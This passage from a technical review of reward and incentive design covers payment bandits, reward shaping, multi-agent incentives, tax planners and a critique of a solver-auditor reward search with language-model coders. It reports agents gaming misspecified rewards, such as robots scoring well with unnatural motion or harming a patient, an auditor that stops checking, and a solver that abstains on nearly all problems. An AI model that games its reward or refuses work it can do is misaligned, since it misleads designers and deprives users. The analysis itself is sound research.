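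Liu and Ratliff's algorithm checks for this by repeating the last payment that worked immediately after each refusal. If the agent refuses that payment too, the required amount has moved out of range and the search stops. The algorithm then adds a margin to cover future changes in the agent's averages, and this margin shrinks as the agent gains experience.

The designer also has to keep paying for some bad actions. The required payment depends on which action the agent likes best, and that action may be useless to the designer. If the agent has rarely tried it, one lucky result can raise its average a lot. The algorithm therefore pays for each bad action a moderate number of times to stabilise the agent's estimates, whereas an ordinary bandit method would stop choosing those actions.

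An agent that explores may refuse a generous offer by chance, which makes its responses less informative. Liu and Ratliff assume the probability of this falls roughly as 1/√t. Their algorithm repeats each search several times, tests the resulting payments from lowest to highest, and drops an action only if it loses most of a series of comparisons.

The table shows how fast the guaranteed limit on total regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The last column gives the average per round for T = 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions.

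| Agent | Method | Growth of regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its values | Scheid and colleagues | T^(1/2) | 0.01 |
| Learns, never explores | Liu and Ratliff | T^(1/2) | 0.01 |
| Knows its values, sometimes explores | Dogan and colleagues | T^(11/12) | 0.46 |
| Knows its values, sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | T^(1/2) | 0.01 |
| Learns and sometimes explores | Liu and Ratliff | T^(2/3) | 0.05 |

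These results apply only loosely to trained neural networks. The agent in Liu and Ratliff's model keeps payments separate from its averages, so its estimate of an action's value doesn't change when the payments stop. A network trained on its own reward plus the payment doesn't separate the two, so past payments shape its weights and may still affect its behaviour after the designer stops paying.

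### A budget for a sequence of decisions

In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that makes several decisions in a row, such as a driver choosing a route. The designer knows the agent's rewards and can divide a budget among bonuses for particular actions in particular states. The agent then follows the plan with the highest total reward. If several plans tie, it picks the one the designer prefers.

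In one of their examples, the agent can take the following paths.

| Path | Agent's reward | Designer's reward | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's favourite | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Compromise | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Designer's favourite | 6 | 5 | 2 |

A budget of 1 is enough to get the compromise, but a budget of 0.99 has no effect. Ben-Porat and colleagues say that such jumps make the usual bilevel methods unsuitable, since two nearly identical sets of bonuses can have very different results.

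The problem is NP-hard even when the agent reaches one of several states at random and makes only one decision there. The designer has to choose which decisions to induce with a limited budget of rewards, which is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a limited space. Suppose the budget is 10, and three decisions worth 9, 7 and 7 to the designer require rewards of 6, 5 and 5. The first decision gives the most value per unit of reward, but inducing it leaves too little for either of the others. The designer does better to induce the other two, for a total value of 14. With many states, checking every combination becomes impractical.

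Ben-Porat and colleagues found efficient approximations for two kinds of environment. Their STAR algorithm handles trees, in which chance can affect each move but only one route leads to each state. It achieves at least the best value possible with budget B if the designer can use a slightly larger budget, B(1 + α). An efficient bonus only just compensates the agent, leaving it with the same total reward as it would have had without bonuses. STAR can therefore work backwards from the ends of the tree, deciding how to split the budget at each branch. Halving α makes the bound on its running time eight times as large.

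DFAR handles deterministic environments, where several routes may lead to the same state. With H decisions in sequence and a chosen precision ε, it may exceed the budget by up to Hε, and it comes within Hε of the best value. For ten decisions and a precision of 0.01, both bounds are 0.1. If all the rewards are multiples of ε, DFAR finds the optimum without exceeding the budget.

Neither guarantee covers environments with both chance events and several routes to the same state, and most of the grid worlds and games in reward-design experiments have both.

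### Agents that pay each other

Agents can also reward each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) give each agent an incentive function that sets how much it rewards the others for their actions. They call the method LIO.

One test game is the Escape Room. In the smallest version, one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Neither agent gains by pulling the lever for the other, so ordinary learners get stuck. If the agent at the door gave the other 2 points for pulling the lever, the agent at the lever would gain 1 overall and the agent at the door would still have 8.

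Adding "give a reward" to the list of available actions doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with what happens later in the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many training updates. LIO therefore trains the incentive function separately:

1. All the agents play an episode and receive payments.
2. Each recipient updates its policy on its own reward plus the payments.
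3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

The last step differentiates through the recipients' update, so it computes a one-step hypergradient, as LIRPG does. This requires access to the recipients' learning rules and weights, or a model of them. Yang and colleagues also built a version in which each agent learns such a model.

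In a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents that follow exact gradients provably converge to mutual cooperation. In the Escape Room experiments, LIO consistently reached the best joint outcome. In Cleanup, where some agents must clean so that others can harvest, LIO agents found a nearly optimal division of labour.

LIO counts the rewards an agent gives to others against that agent when training its incentive function, but not when training its policy. The results show that agents can learn to influence each other, but not that they would reach the same outcome if giving a reward also reduced the reward used to train the giver's policy, much as an ordinary payment leaves the payer with less money.

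### Paying several independent agents

Wei and colleagues study a designer who pays several agents whose actions don't affect one another. This setup avoids the cycles of the solver-auditor game, but the designer's value still depends on what the agents do together.

In a small example, agent 1 changes its behaviour for a payment of 1 and agent 2 for a payment of 2. The designer gains 5 if one of them changes and 6 if both do.

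| Payments to agents 1 and 2 | Designer's gain | After payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. A local search that starts at the first row would stay there, because any small payment costs money without changing anyone's behaviour, and it would miss the 4 available in the second row.

The method of Wei and colleagues adjusts the payments and a set of assumed policies together to raise the designer's value while shrinking the gap between the assumed policies and the agents' best responses. If improving the designer's value alone would not close the gap quickly enough, the algorithm adds just enough of a push towards the best responses to do so. Like the penalty method, it avoids inverting a matrix of second derivatives.

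They prove that after K steps of size ξ, the best point so far is within an error of order

√ξ + √(1/(ξK))

of meeting the conditions for a stationary point. With a fixed step size, the first term never shrinks, however long the search runs. The best balance is to make ξ proportional to 1/√K, which gives an error of order K^(−1/4). Reducing the error to a tenth then takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

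The proof requires the gap to be differentiable at every point the search visits, but it may not be differentiable at ties, where all the paying stationary points in the example lie. The proof also uses a version of the PL condition, which softmax policies can meet only if their log-odds stay bounded.

The experiment used two robots in a 6 × 6 grid. Each robot received a reward of 10 at its preferred goal and 8 at a less preferred one, and the designer wanted both robots to end at less preferred goals. All three runs began with payments of 2 but different assumed policies.

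| Starting policies | Final payments | Designer's value after payments |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' best responses to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Policies that maximise the designer's value | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Only robot 1 likely to reach its less preferred goal | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

The search did well only when it started from the behaviour the designer wanted, which is possible when the designer can calculate that behaviour in advance, as in this grid. When the search started from the robots' own best responses, it converged to a nearly worthless result that still satisfies the theorem.

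### Contracts that agents can refuse

An agent with its own goals may also decline to take part, so a contract must leave it at least as well off as refusing would. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026), the designer chooses how many agents to recruit and how to pay them. Because testing each contract means training all the agents, the designer searches using Bayesian optimisation, which fits one model to the designer's score and others to the participation requirements, then looks for contracts that are valuable to the designer and likely to be acceptable to the agents.

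Molina Concha and colleagues tested a version of Cleanup with five harvesters, to which the designer could add up to five cleaners. A tax on the harvesters' rewards paid the cleaners. The cleaners had to earn at least zero on average, and the harvesters had to do no worse than without the contract. They ran the search with five random seeds, trying 20 contracts each time, including ten initial ones.

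The best contract recruited all five cleaners with a tax of only 4%. Each harvester's return rose from 30.27 without cleaners to 49.96, while each cleaner earned 0.28. The cleaners received little more than the minimum they would accept, and nearly all the benefit went to the harvesters, because the objective rewards total output and requires only that the cleaners don't lose by taking part. A designer who wants an even split has to include that in W.

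The results compare the contract only with having no cleaners, so they don't show whether Bayesian optimisation beats a simpler search. With just two numbers to choose, a coarse grid might have worked nearly as well.

### A planner that sets taxes

Taxes let the designer change incentives without paying from its own budget. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income tax rates for simulated workers who were also learning. All the workers faced the same tax brackets, and the planner shared the revenue equally among them. For example, if two workers earn 100 and 20, a 30% tax raises 36. Each worker gets back 18, leaving them with 88 and 32. A higher rate would narrow the gap further but make working less worthwhile.

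In the main simulation, four or ten workers with different skills gathered materials, traded and built houses over ten tax years of 100 steps each. Workers gained utility from income and lost it through labour. The planner could observe trades but not skills. Zheng and colleagues had it maximise either the product of equality and productivity or an average of the workers' utilities weighted towards those with low incomes.

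Training both levels together was unstable. Workers are bad at earning money early in training, so they can learn to stop working if taxes and labour costs are heavy. Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs gradually, then taxes, and at first set the tax rates almost at random. The workers could see the current rates, so they learned roughly how to respond to many schedules before the planner began to optimise. The planner then didn't have to wait for them to learn from scratch after each change.

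The first test was a one-step economy, where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the best tax, and the planner found nearly the same rates. In one layout of the larger simulation, with four workers, the planner's tax beat the Saez tax by 8% on the weighted average of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. It did so even though the workers learned ways to reduce their tax bills.

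The gains are evidence about the simulated economy, where the Saez formula's assumptions don't hold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare and assumes that workers respond only in the ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers can also move abroad or change how they report income. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls its results a proof of concept and does not endorse them for policymaking.

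The tax planner is the only system described here that researchers also tried with people. An earlier paper from the project, *The AI Economist* (2020), reports an online experiment in which an AI-designed tax achieved a similar balance of equality and productivity to the Saez tax. The participants were playing a game for small sums, so the experiment tested the tax on human decisions but not in a real economy. The other methods are supported only by proofs and simulations. Dogan and colleagues, for instance, mention energy-storage programmes run by Tesla and the utility PG&E, but tested their payment method only on simulated contracts.

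## What happened when the rewards of language-model agents were searched?

Most of the earlier experiments used small simulated agents. Agarwal and colleagues ran a reward search on two language models, a solver that writes computer programs and an auditor that looks for bugs in them. By the end of training, the solver wrote about half as many wrong programs as it did under any of the fixed rewards in the main comparison. However, the search records suggest that the bandit method chose among rewards almost at random, so something else may explain the improvement.

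### Programs, tests and scores

Both agents start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 7 billion weights. The solver reads a programming problem and either writes a Python program or abstains. The auditor reads the problem and the program, then either stays silent or writes one assertion. The assertion is a line of code that should hold for a correct program and fail for this one if it has a bug.

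A sandbox runs the program on the benchmark's tests to determine whether it is correct, and on the auditor's assertion to determine whether the auditor has flagged it. The designer's values are those of the solver-auditor game, with an additional value for answers cut off at the length limit.

| Outcome | Designer's value |
|---|---|
| Correct program, not flagged | 1 |
| Wrong program, flagged (caught error) | 0.5 |
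| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Answer cut off at the length limit | 0 |
| Correct program, flagged (false positive) | −0.3 |
| Wrong program, not flagged (silent failure) | −1 |

The problems come from three public collections, and about nine in ten are from APPS. The agents trained on 3,609 problems. For the main evaluation, the solver answered 200 other problems eight times each.

### How GRPO uses rewards

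Both agents learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each problem, the solver writes a group of eight answers. If answer i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of answers with negative ones. Adding 5 to every reward in the group doesn't change the advantages, because the mean also rises by 5. Doubling every reward doesn't change them either, because the standard deviation also doubles. Only the relative differences within a group matter, so if all eight rewards are equal, the solver learns nothing from that problem.

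This weakens the designer's control over the size of an incentive. Suppose a problem is too hard for the solver, which writes seven wrong programs and abstains once. If a wrong program earns 0 and an abstention earns 0.1, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong program has −0.38. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 would change neither advantage. On an easy problem with seven correct programs worth 1 and one abstention worth 0.1, the abstention has an advantage of −2.65. A gap of 0.1 on the hard problem produces advantages as large as a gap of 0.9 does on the easy one. The relative sizes of the gaps matter only when a group contains at least three different rewards.

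In each of the 80 rounds, the solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed. The auditor's groups consist of eight responses to the same program. Training changes only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters, and each agent keeps its adapters from one round to the next (a warm start).

### Eight profiles

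At the start of each round, the search picks one of eight reward profiles for both agents. Every profile gives the solver a reward of 1 for a correct program, but the other rewards vary.

| Profile | Solver abstains | Silent failure | Caught error | Change for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | none |
| Medium abstention | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1 | none |
| High abstention | 0.55 | 0.1 | −1 | none |
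| Strict | 0.1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | none |
| Lenient | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.4 | none |
| Audit-seeking | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | catches earn more, false positives cost less |
| Averse to false positives | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | catches earn less, false positives cost more |
| Silent-failure penalty | 0.1 | −0.55 | −1 | missed errors cost much more |

The picker is discounted Thompson sampling with a discount of 0.9, and it begins by trying every profile once.

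### The runs without a search

Agarwal and colleagues compared the search with three other ways of training, each with the same total number of training steps:

- In the solver-only run, the solver trains alone for 150 steps per round. It earns 1 for a correct program and 0 for anything else.
- In the fixed-binary run, both agents train. The solver has the same rewards as in the solver-only run. The auditor earns 1 for catching an error or for writing an assertion that a correct program passes, and 0 otherwise.
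- In the fixed-default run, both agents train under the default profile throughout.

None of these runs gives the solver more for abstaining than for a silent failure. In the solver-only and fixed-binary runs, both earn 0. Under the default profile, both earn 0.1, so the solver has a reason to abstain only while the auditor is catching errors. If the auditor goes silent, as it did in the fixed-default run, the solver earns 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for an abstention or a wrong program, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under GRPO. The three comparison runs therefore gave the solver effectively the same reward for much of the training.

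### Fewer wrong programs

The main measure is the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program, whether or not the auditor caught it. Agarwal and colleagues call this the solver's hallucination rate.

| Run | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Solver-only | 0.622 |
| Fixed-binary | 0.608 |
| Fixed-default | 0.598 |
| Reward search | 0.286 |

The rate in the reward-search run was 0.619 after its first round, about where the other three runs ended. Its final rate of 0.286 is 52% below that of the best comparison run. *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* (Hazan, 2026), a forum post by one of the paper's four authors, had earlier reported a reduction of roughly 32% on validation problems. The training, the evaluation or the comparison must have changed between the two accounts.

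The designer's value also improved with the search, from below zero to steadily positive. It stayed near zero in the fixed-binary run and negative in the fixed-default run. Zero is a low standard, though, because a solver that always abstains scores 0.1 without writing any programs. Both pairs with fixed rewards scored less than that. In a smaller evaluation, the final pair from the search scored 0.213, which is 0.113 more than always abstaining.

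Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the solver was abstaining on the right problems by blocking the abstention marker, so that the solver had to write a program every time. The programs failed on 86% of the validation problems where the solver would normally have abstained, compared with 58% of all validation problems. This suggests that the solver had learned, to some extent, which problems it could not solve.

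The same test gives a rough idea of where the improvement came from. If forcing an answer doesn't affect the problems that the solver would have attempted anyway, the solver normally abstains on about 34% of samples (0.286 + 0.86 × 0.34 ≈ 0.58). When it has to answer everything, it fails 58% of the time, not much less than the 61.9% at the start. So roughly nine-tenths of the fall in wrong programs came from abstaining and only about a tenth from writing better programs. Only about 14% of the abstentions, or 5% of all samples, replaced a program that would have been correct.

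Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of attempted programs that were correct rose substantially with the search on validation problems, while in the solver-only run it peaked at round 4 and then stayed roughly flat. A solver can raise this share by skipping the hardest problems, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that the search improved the solver's programming.

### Performance on new problems

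The next test used 400 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark not used in training. The solver from the search submitted wrong programs on 56.75% of them, compared with 84.00% for the fixed-binary solver and 85.25% for the original model. Its submitted programs were also correct more often than those of the other solvers. But it solved fewer problems than the fixed-binary solver, and the designer's value was lower than for the untrained model, the fixed-binary run or the solver-only run.

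Agarwal and colleagues attribute the low value to too much abstention on problems unlike those in training. But the solver would have failed 99% of the problems on which it abstained, so abstaining lost almost no correct programs. Abstaining could still lower the value, because a caught error is worth 0.5 to the designer and an abstention only 0.1. Replacing a caught error with an abstention therefore loses 0.4, while replacing a silent failure with one gains 1.1. This means that abstaining on a problem the solver would have failed lowers the value only if the auditor would have caught the error with a probability above 1.1/1.5, or 73%. If the auditors caught fewer errors than that, abstention can't explain the low value, and a weaker auditor in the searched pair is one possible cause. During training, that auditor did catch fewer errors than the one in the fixed-binary run.

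Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the value table to the new problems or continuing the search on them. Either would require the designer to decide again how much an abstention is worth.

### Why the auditor went silent

By round 46 of the fixed-default run, the auditor was silent 99.7% of the time, and the designer's value was −0.166. On LiveCodeBench, the final pair scored −0.7475, about the score of a pair that solves one problem in eight and catches no errors.

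Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the inspection game, arguing that as the solver improved and correct programs became common, the auditor lost its reason to check. But about 60% of the solver's validation samples were still wrong at the end of that run. In the simple game, where a check always reveals the truth, an auditor facing that error rate would get an average reward of about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per program by checking everything. Staying silent would get it only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, since the default profile gives a reward of 0.05 for silence about a correct program. Under the game's incentives, this auditor would keep checking unless errors were much rarer on the training problems.

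A more likely cause is that exposing a bug with a single line of code is difficult and the default profile penalises failed attempts heavily. The auditor loses 2 for an invalid assertion and 0.15 for one that misses a real bug, but loses nothing for staying silent about a wrong program. Suppose that 30% of the auditor's assertions about wrong programs catch the bug, 50% miss it and 20% are invalid. Its average reward for writing an assertion is then 0.3 − 0.075 − 0.4 = −0.175, so staying silent earns a higher reward even if every program is wrong.

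GRPO makes this worse in two ways. If the auditor writes seven harmless assertions about a correct program and stays silent once, the 0.05 reward for silence is enough to give the silent response an advantage of 2.65. Once the auditor is silent 99.7% of the time, about 98% of its groups consist of eight silences with equal rewards, so it learns almost nothing that could make it start checking again.

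The fixed-binary auditor stayed active. It earned nothing for silence and 1 for an assertion that a correct program passed, so it always had a reason to write something. The choice between these two sets of auditor rewards seems to have mattered a great deal, and neither set was found by a search.

### Other variations

Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different rounds of the search to separate the two agents' contributions. The corners of their table show the designer's value for pairings of agents from the first and last rounds.

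| | First-round auditor | Last-round auditor |
|---|---|---|
| First-round solver | −0.053 | 0.085 |
| Last-round solver | 0.176 | 0.213 |

Most of the gain came from the solver. Auditors from round 22 did best, averaging 0.197, compared with 0.173 for those from the last round. Each pair produced only 400 samples, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the auditor kept improving after the early rounds. The gain also didn't depend on pairing a solver with the auditor it had trained alongside.

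In another run, with a smaller auditor of 3 billion weights, the pair reached a value of 0.17, so the method can work when the auditor is weaker than the solver. Agarwal and colleagues also tried sending the auditor's assertion back to the solver for a second attempt. This corrected 15 wrong programs and broke 4 correct ones in the fixed-binary pair, but corrected 10 and broke 13 in the pair from the search. The search therefore had not made the auditor's feedback more useful for repairs.

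They also varied how often the search picked a new profile while keeping the total training almost constant. Picking 40 times, with 150 steps per agent in each round, gave a better final pair than picking 80 times with 75 steps. Picking 160 times with 38 steps gave the worst. They interpret this as support for two timescales. That may well be right, but the search also did best when it had the fewest opportunities to use what it had learned, and the first eight of those 40 rounds only went through the list.

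### Did the search learn which rewards were better?

Over the 80 rounds of the main run, the picker used every profile between 8 and 11 times. Its final estimates of their values ranged from 0.2603 for medium abstention to 0.2777 for lenient, a difference of about 0.017. The picker chose between profiles using random draws with a standard deviation of about 0.37 for a typical profile, roughly 20 times that difference, so the highest-rated profile would have drawn a better score than the lowest-rated one only 51% of the time. These figures use the noise setting of 0.55 from the paper's list of training settings. The paper's description of the algorithm gives 0.65, which would make the choices even more random.

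The estimates may have been further apart earlier in training, but a strong and lasting preference would have made the counts uneven. If the picker had chosen profiles at random, the counts would typically have differed from 10 by about 3. They were more even than that, probably because discounted Thompson sampling tends to return to neglected profiles.

Close estimates are to be expected with a warm start, because each score mostly reflects earlier rounds. Agarwal and colleagues defend the default profile as a strong baseline because the picker's final estimate for it was 0.271, the third highest of the eight, but it gave a negative value when they held it fixed for the whole run. The 0.271 estimate reflects how the default profile did when it briefly took over a pair that the other profiles had trained. A commenter on Hazan's post raised the same doubt about using the estimate as evidence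 for the baseline.

If the choices were close to random, the list of profiles may explain the result better than the picker does. Suppose that on some problem the solver writes only wrong programs and abstentions, and the auditor catches nothing. Medium abstention, high abstention, strict and the silent-failure penalty all reward abstaining more than a wrong program. The gap between the two rewards ranges from 0.1 to 0.65, but GRPO rescales rewards within the group, so all four profiles push the solver equally hard towards abstaining. Lenient pushes it towards wrong programs, and the remaining three profiles don't push it either way.

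The picker used the four profiles that favour abstention in 39 rounds, the lenient profile in 11 and the neutral ones in 30. Any roughly even mixture of the eight, in any order, would have taught the solver to abstain on problems it could not solve. The three comparison runs did not teach it to abstain on these problems, and abstention accounts for most of the improvement.

### The missing comparisons

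The search differs from the fixed-default run in three ways. It includes rewards that favour abstention over silent failure, changes the rewards during training, and uses past scores to choose them. Two more runs would separate the effects of these differences.

| Run | Favours abstention over silent failure | Rewards change | Choices use scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-default | no | no | no |
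| Average profile, held fixed | yes | no | no |
| Random switching | on balance | yes | no |
| Reward search | on balance | yes | yes |

The latest version of the paper includes neither an average profile nor random switching. It also tests only one of the eight profiles on its own, so it can't compare the search with the best fixed profile. Keeping the silent-failure penalty fixed, for instance, would have given the solver a reason to abstain from the beginning.

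In the discussion of the post, the commenter suggested comparing the default profile with the average of the profiles the search had used, weighted by how often it used each. Hazan replied that this was a good idea and that the authors could add the comparison, though he didn't expect it to change the results. He also argued that a good result for the average would still support the method, since nobody could find the average without running the bandit.

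That argument is not convincing here, because the search used the profiles almost equally. The designer could have calculated nearly the same average from the original list before any training. The argument would be convincing if the search had strongly favoured some profiles.

| Event | Default | Plain average of the list | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver abstains | 0.1 | 0.169 | 0.172 |
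| Solver, silent failure | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Solver, caught error | −1 | −1.025 | −1.018 |
| Auditor silent about a wrong program | 0 | −0.069 | −0.069 |

The two averages are almost identical, and both differ from the default profile in important ways. Under both averages, the solver receives a higher reward for abstaining than for a silent failure, and the auditor receives a penalty for staying silent about an error.

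Still, Hazan could be right that the average profile would do badly. Agarwal and colleagues ran one more version of solver-only training, in which an abstention earned 0.1 and a wrong program 0. The solver ended up abstaining on 97.5% of validation samples, and wrote correct programs for 1.5% and wrong ones for 1%. It did poorly even on the reward it was trained on, averaging about 0.11. Judging by the forced answers in the main run, it would have averaged around 0.4 by attempting every problem.

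GRPO's rescaling probably contributed to this collapse, because it gave the small reward for abstaining on hard problems as much weight as the large loss from abstaining on easy ones. An average profile might cause the same collapse, since it would push the solver towards abstaining on hopeless problems in every round, whereas the search did so in only about half of the rounds and discouraged it in some of the others. The earlier argument that rapid switching between rewards has the same effect as their average assumed that learning responds in proportion to reward. Learning under GRPO doesn't, so the two missing runs could turn out quite differently.

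If the average profile collapsed and random switching did not, that would be good evidence for changing the rewards during training. It would be evidence for the bandit only if the search also did better than random switching. The commenter proposed another useful test, which involves fixing the rewards once the pair is performing well, then continuing training to see whether performance collapses. If it did, that would support the claim that changing rewards can keep the agents performing well when no fixed profile would. The paper does not report this test either.

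### How much can one run show?

Each main result comes from a single training run. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of problems and the randomness of the answers, but not for variation between repeated runs of the same training.

Even so, the difference in wrong programs is probably not due to chance. The three comparison runs gave the solver nearly equivalent rewards, so they work almost like repeats of one another, and they ended within 0.024 of each other. The search ended more than 0.3 below them. The runs with a smaller auditor and with longer rounds also reached positive values. Drawing conclusions from the smaller differences, such as those between schedules, would be much riskier.

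Many laboratories could afford more runs. The fixed-binary and fixed-default runs together took about 45 hours of H100 time (an H100 is a processor widely used for training language models). The search was allocated 60 hours, including 20 for evaluation. Hazan names extra computation and complexity as the main drawback of the approach. This makes it more important to know whether random switching, which would not need a score after every round, would do as well.

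Agarwal and colleagues describe the experiments as an initial test and don't claim to have found the best way of changing rewards. However, the evidence doesn't support their claim that the comparison isolates the effect of choosing profiles adaptively.

### Related ways of training language models

Pasunuru and colleagues' experiment with text-writing models included the control that is missing here, a run that chose rewards at random. The bandit did only slightly better than that run, although the experiment had no second agent for the rewards to influence.

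Much of the related work that Agarwal and colleagues review keeps the rewards fixed. Several recent methods train a model that writes programs together with one that writes tests, often rewarding tests that expose faulty code. These roles resemble the solver and auditor, but the designer usually sets each role's reward in advance. Other methods directly reward abstention or well-calibrated confidence. They would be a stronger baseline than a binary reward, because they target the behaviour that produced most of the gain in the coding experiment.

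Several studies in their review found that a fixed reward for abstaining can lead to near-universal refusal, as it did in the solver-only test. The proposed remedies adapt the reward, in some cases to what the model can currently do. An adaptive rule could respond directly to the number of abstentions instead of to one overall score, for example by lowering the reward for abstaining when the solver starts refusing problems it used to solve.

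## How can a successful search still give the designer the wrong result?

A search can find the profile with the highest score and still give the designer the wrong result. The score may leave out something the designer cares about, hold for only one kind of learner, be highest only by luck, or come from an unrepresentative set of answers. Trying more profiles doesn't correct any of these errors and can make some worse.

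### When the written value is wrong

The outer search maximises the value the designer wrote down, which may differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the designer in the three-task example forgets that wrong answers do harm and scores them 0 instead of −1. Answering the hard task then appears to be worth 0.3, more than the 0.1 for abstaining. The written value is highest, at 0.600, when the learner answers every task, so a successful search settles on a penalty below 1.14. The true value at such a penalty is only 0.200. Picking a penalty between 0 and 4 at random would give a higher true value, 0.309 on average.

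Searches for robot rewards have produced similar results. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task and moved as they expected. Nine of 67 policies for humanoid robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written policies, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, earned about as much, so the benchmark's reward was at fault and not just the training. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

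The study was small, and the raters agreed less about naturalness than about completion. Some designers might not mind an odd walk, but any designer of a care robot would object if it hurt the patient.

A flawed value can also look harmless until the learner improves. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports that more capable agents often earned a higher stated reward but a lower true reward than weaker agents. In some cases, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold.

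A designer who learns the value from data faces a related risk. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that does badly, mainly because training moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare in the data. A low enough expected error does guarantee a good policy, but the designer may not know how low it must be.

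### Treating the stated value as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat a stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that the designer had certain situations in mind and chose a reward that works well there. If the true reward is w*, the probability that the designer states w̃ is

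P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those situations),

where a higher β means a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests a simulated robot that treats its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer had planned for dirt and grass, but 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the original map, so the stated reward gives no evidence about lava's value, and the robot stays uncertain about it. The robot then plans for the worst case among the plausible rewards. Suppose a short route crosses one lava square, a detour reduces the reward by 0.3, and the value of lava could equally well be −1, 0 or 1. A robot that maximised the average reward would cross, because lava is worth 0 on average. The cautious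 robot takes the detour because crossing could reduce the reward by 1.

Robots that used this method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. The method worked even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as one of the familiar types. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that worst-case planning also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good. They add that the candidate rewards must include a reasonable approximation to the true one. The designers in the experiment were also simulated.

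In a reward search, the method has to interpret the designer's value, because the search, not the designer, chose the reward profile. Whether the method helps depends on what the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer scored wrong answers at 0 while thinking only about the easy and middle tasks. The learner should answer both tasks whether a wrong answer is worth 0 or −1, so if the two scores seemed equally likely before the designer chose 0, they still do. Answering the hard task is then worth either 0.3 or −0.4, so a cautious search would favour abstaining, which is correct.

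Now suppose the designer had all three tasks in mind and made the same mistake. With β = 10, and a designer who can state only 0 or −1, the method lowers the probability of the correct value, −1, from 50% to 19%. This is because, under its assumptions, a designer who minded wrong answers would probably have stated a value that discouraged them on the hard task. Inverse reward design therefore helps with situations the designer overlooked, but it can increase confidence in a mistake about situations the designer considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic errors by the designer.

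The same caution is useful when a designer has chosen numbers loosely. Agarwal and colleagues explain that their table of values expresses an order of preference more than exact magnitudes, but their search averages the magnitudes. The next table shows the effect this can have in the three-task example. In every row, a right answer is worth 1, an abstention is worth less, and a wrong answer is worth least. Only the penalty changes in the learner's own rewards.

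| Value of a wrong answer | Value of an abstention | Tasks worth answering | Loss at penalty 1 | Loss at penalty 2 | Loss at penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | easy and middle | 0.167 | 0 | 0.033 |
| −1 | 0.3 | easy only | 0.267 | 0.033 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | all three | 0 | 0.020 | 0.160 |

Each row has a different best penalty, but a penalty of 2 never loses more than 0.033, so a designer who is unsure which row is right can still choose 2.

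This comparison can't help with an outcome that is missing from every row, such as a program that passes its tests and also deletes the user's files. To find such outcomes, the designer has to look at behaviour in new situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) automates part of this by searching for environments in which the stated reward may cause bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward. With simulated designers, this method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. In one revealing environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the self-driving car crashed.

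Another check is to ask people which behaviours they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's preferences. It warns that the measure may mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

### When the reward fits only one learner

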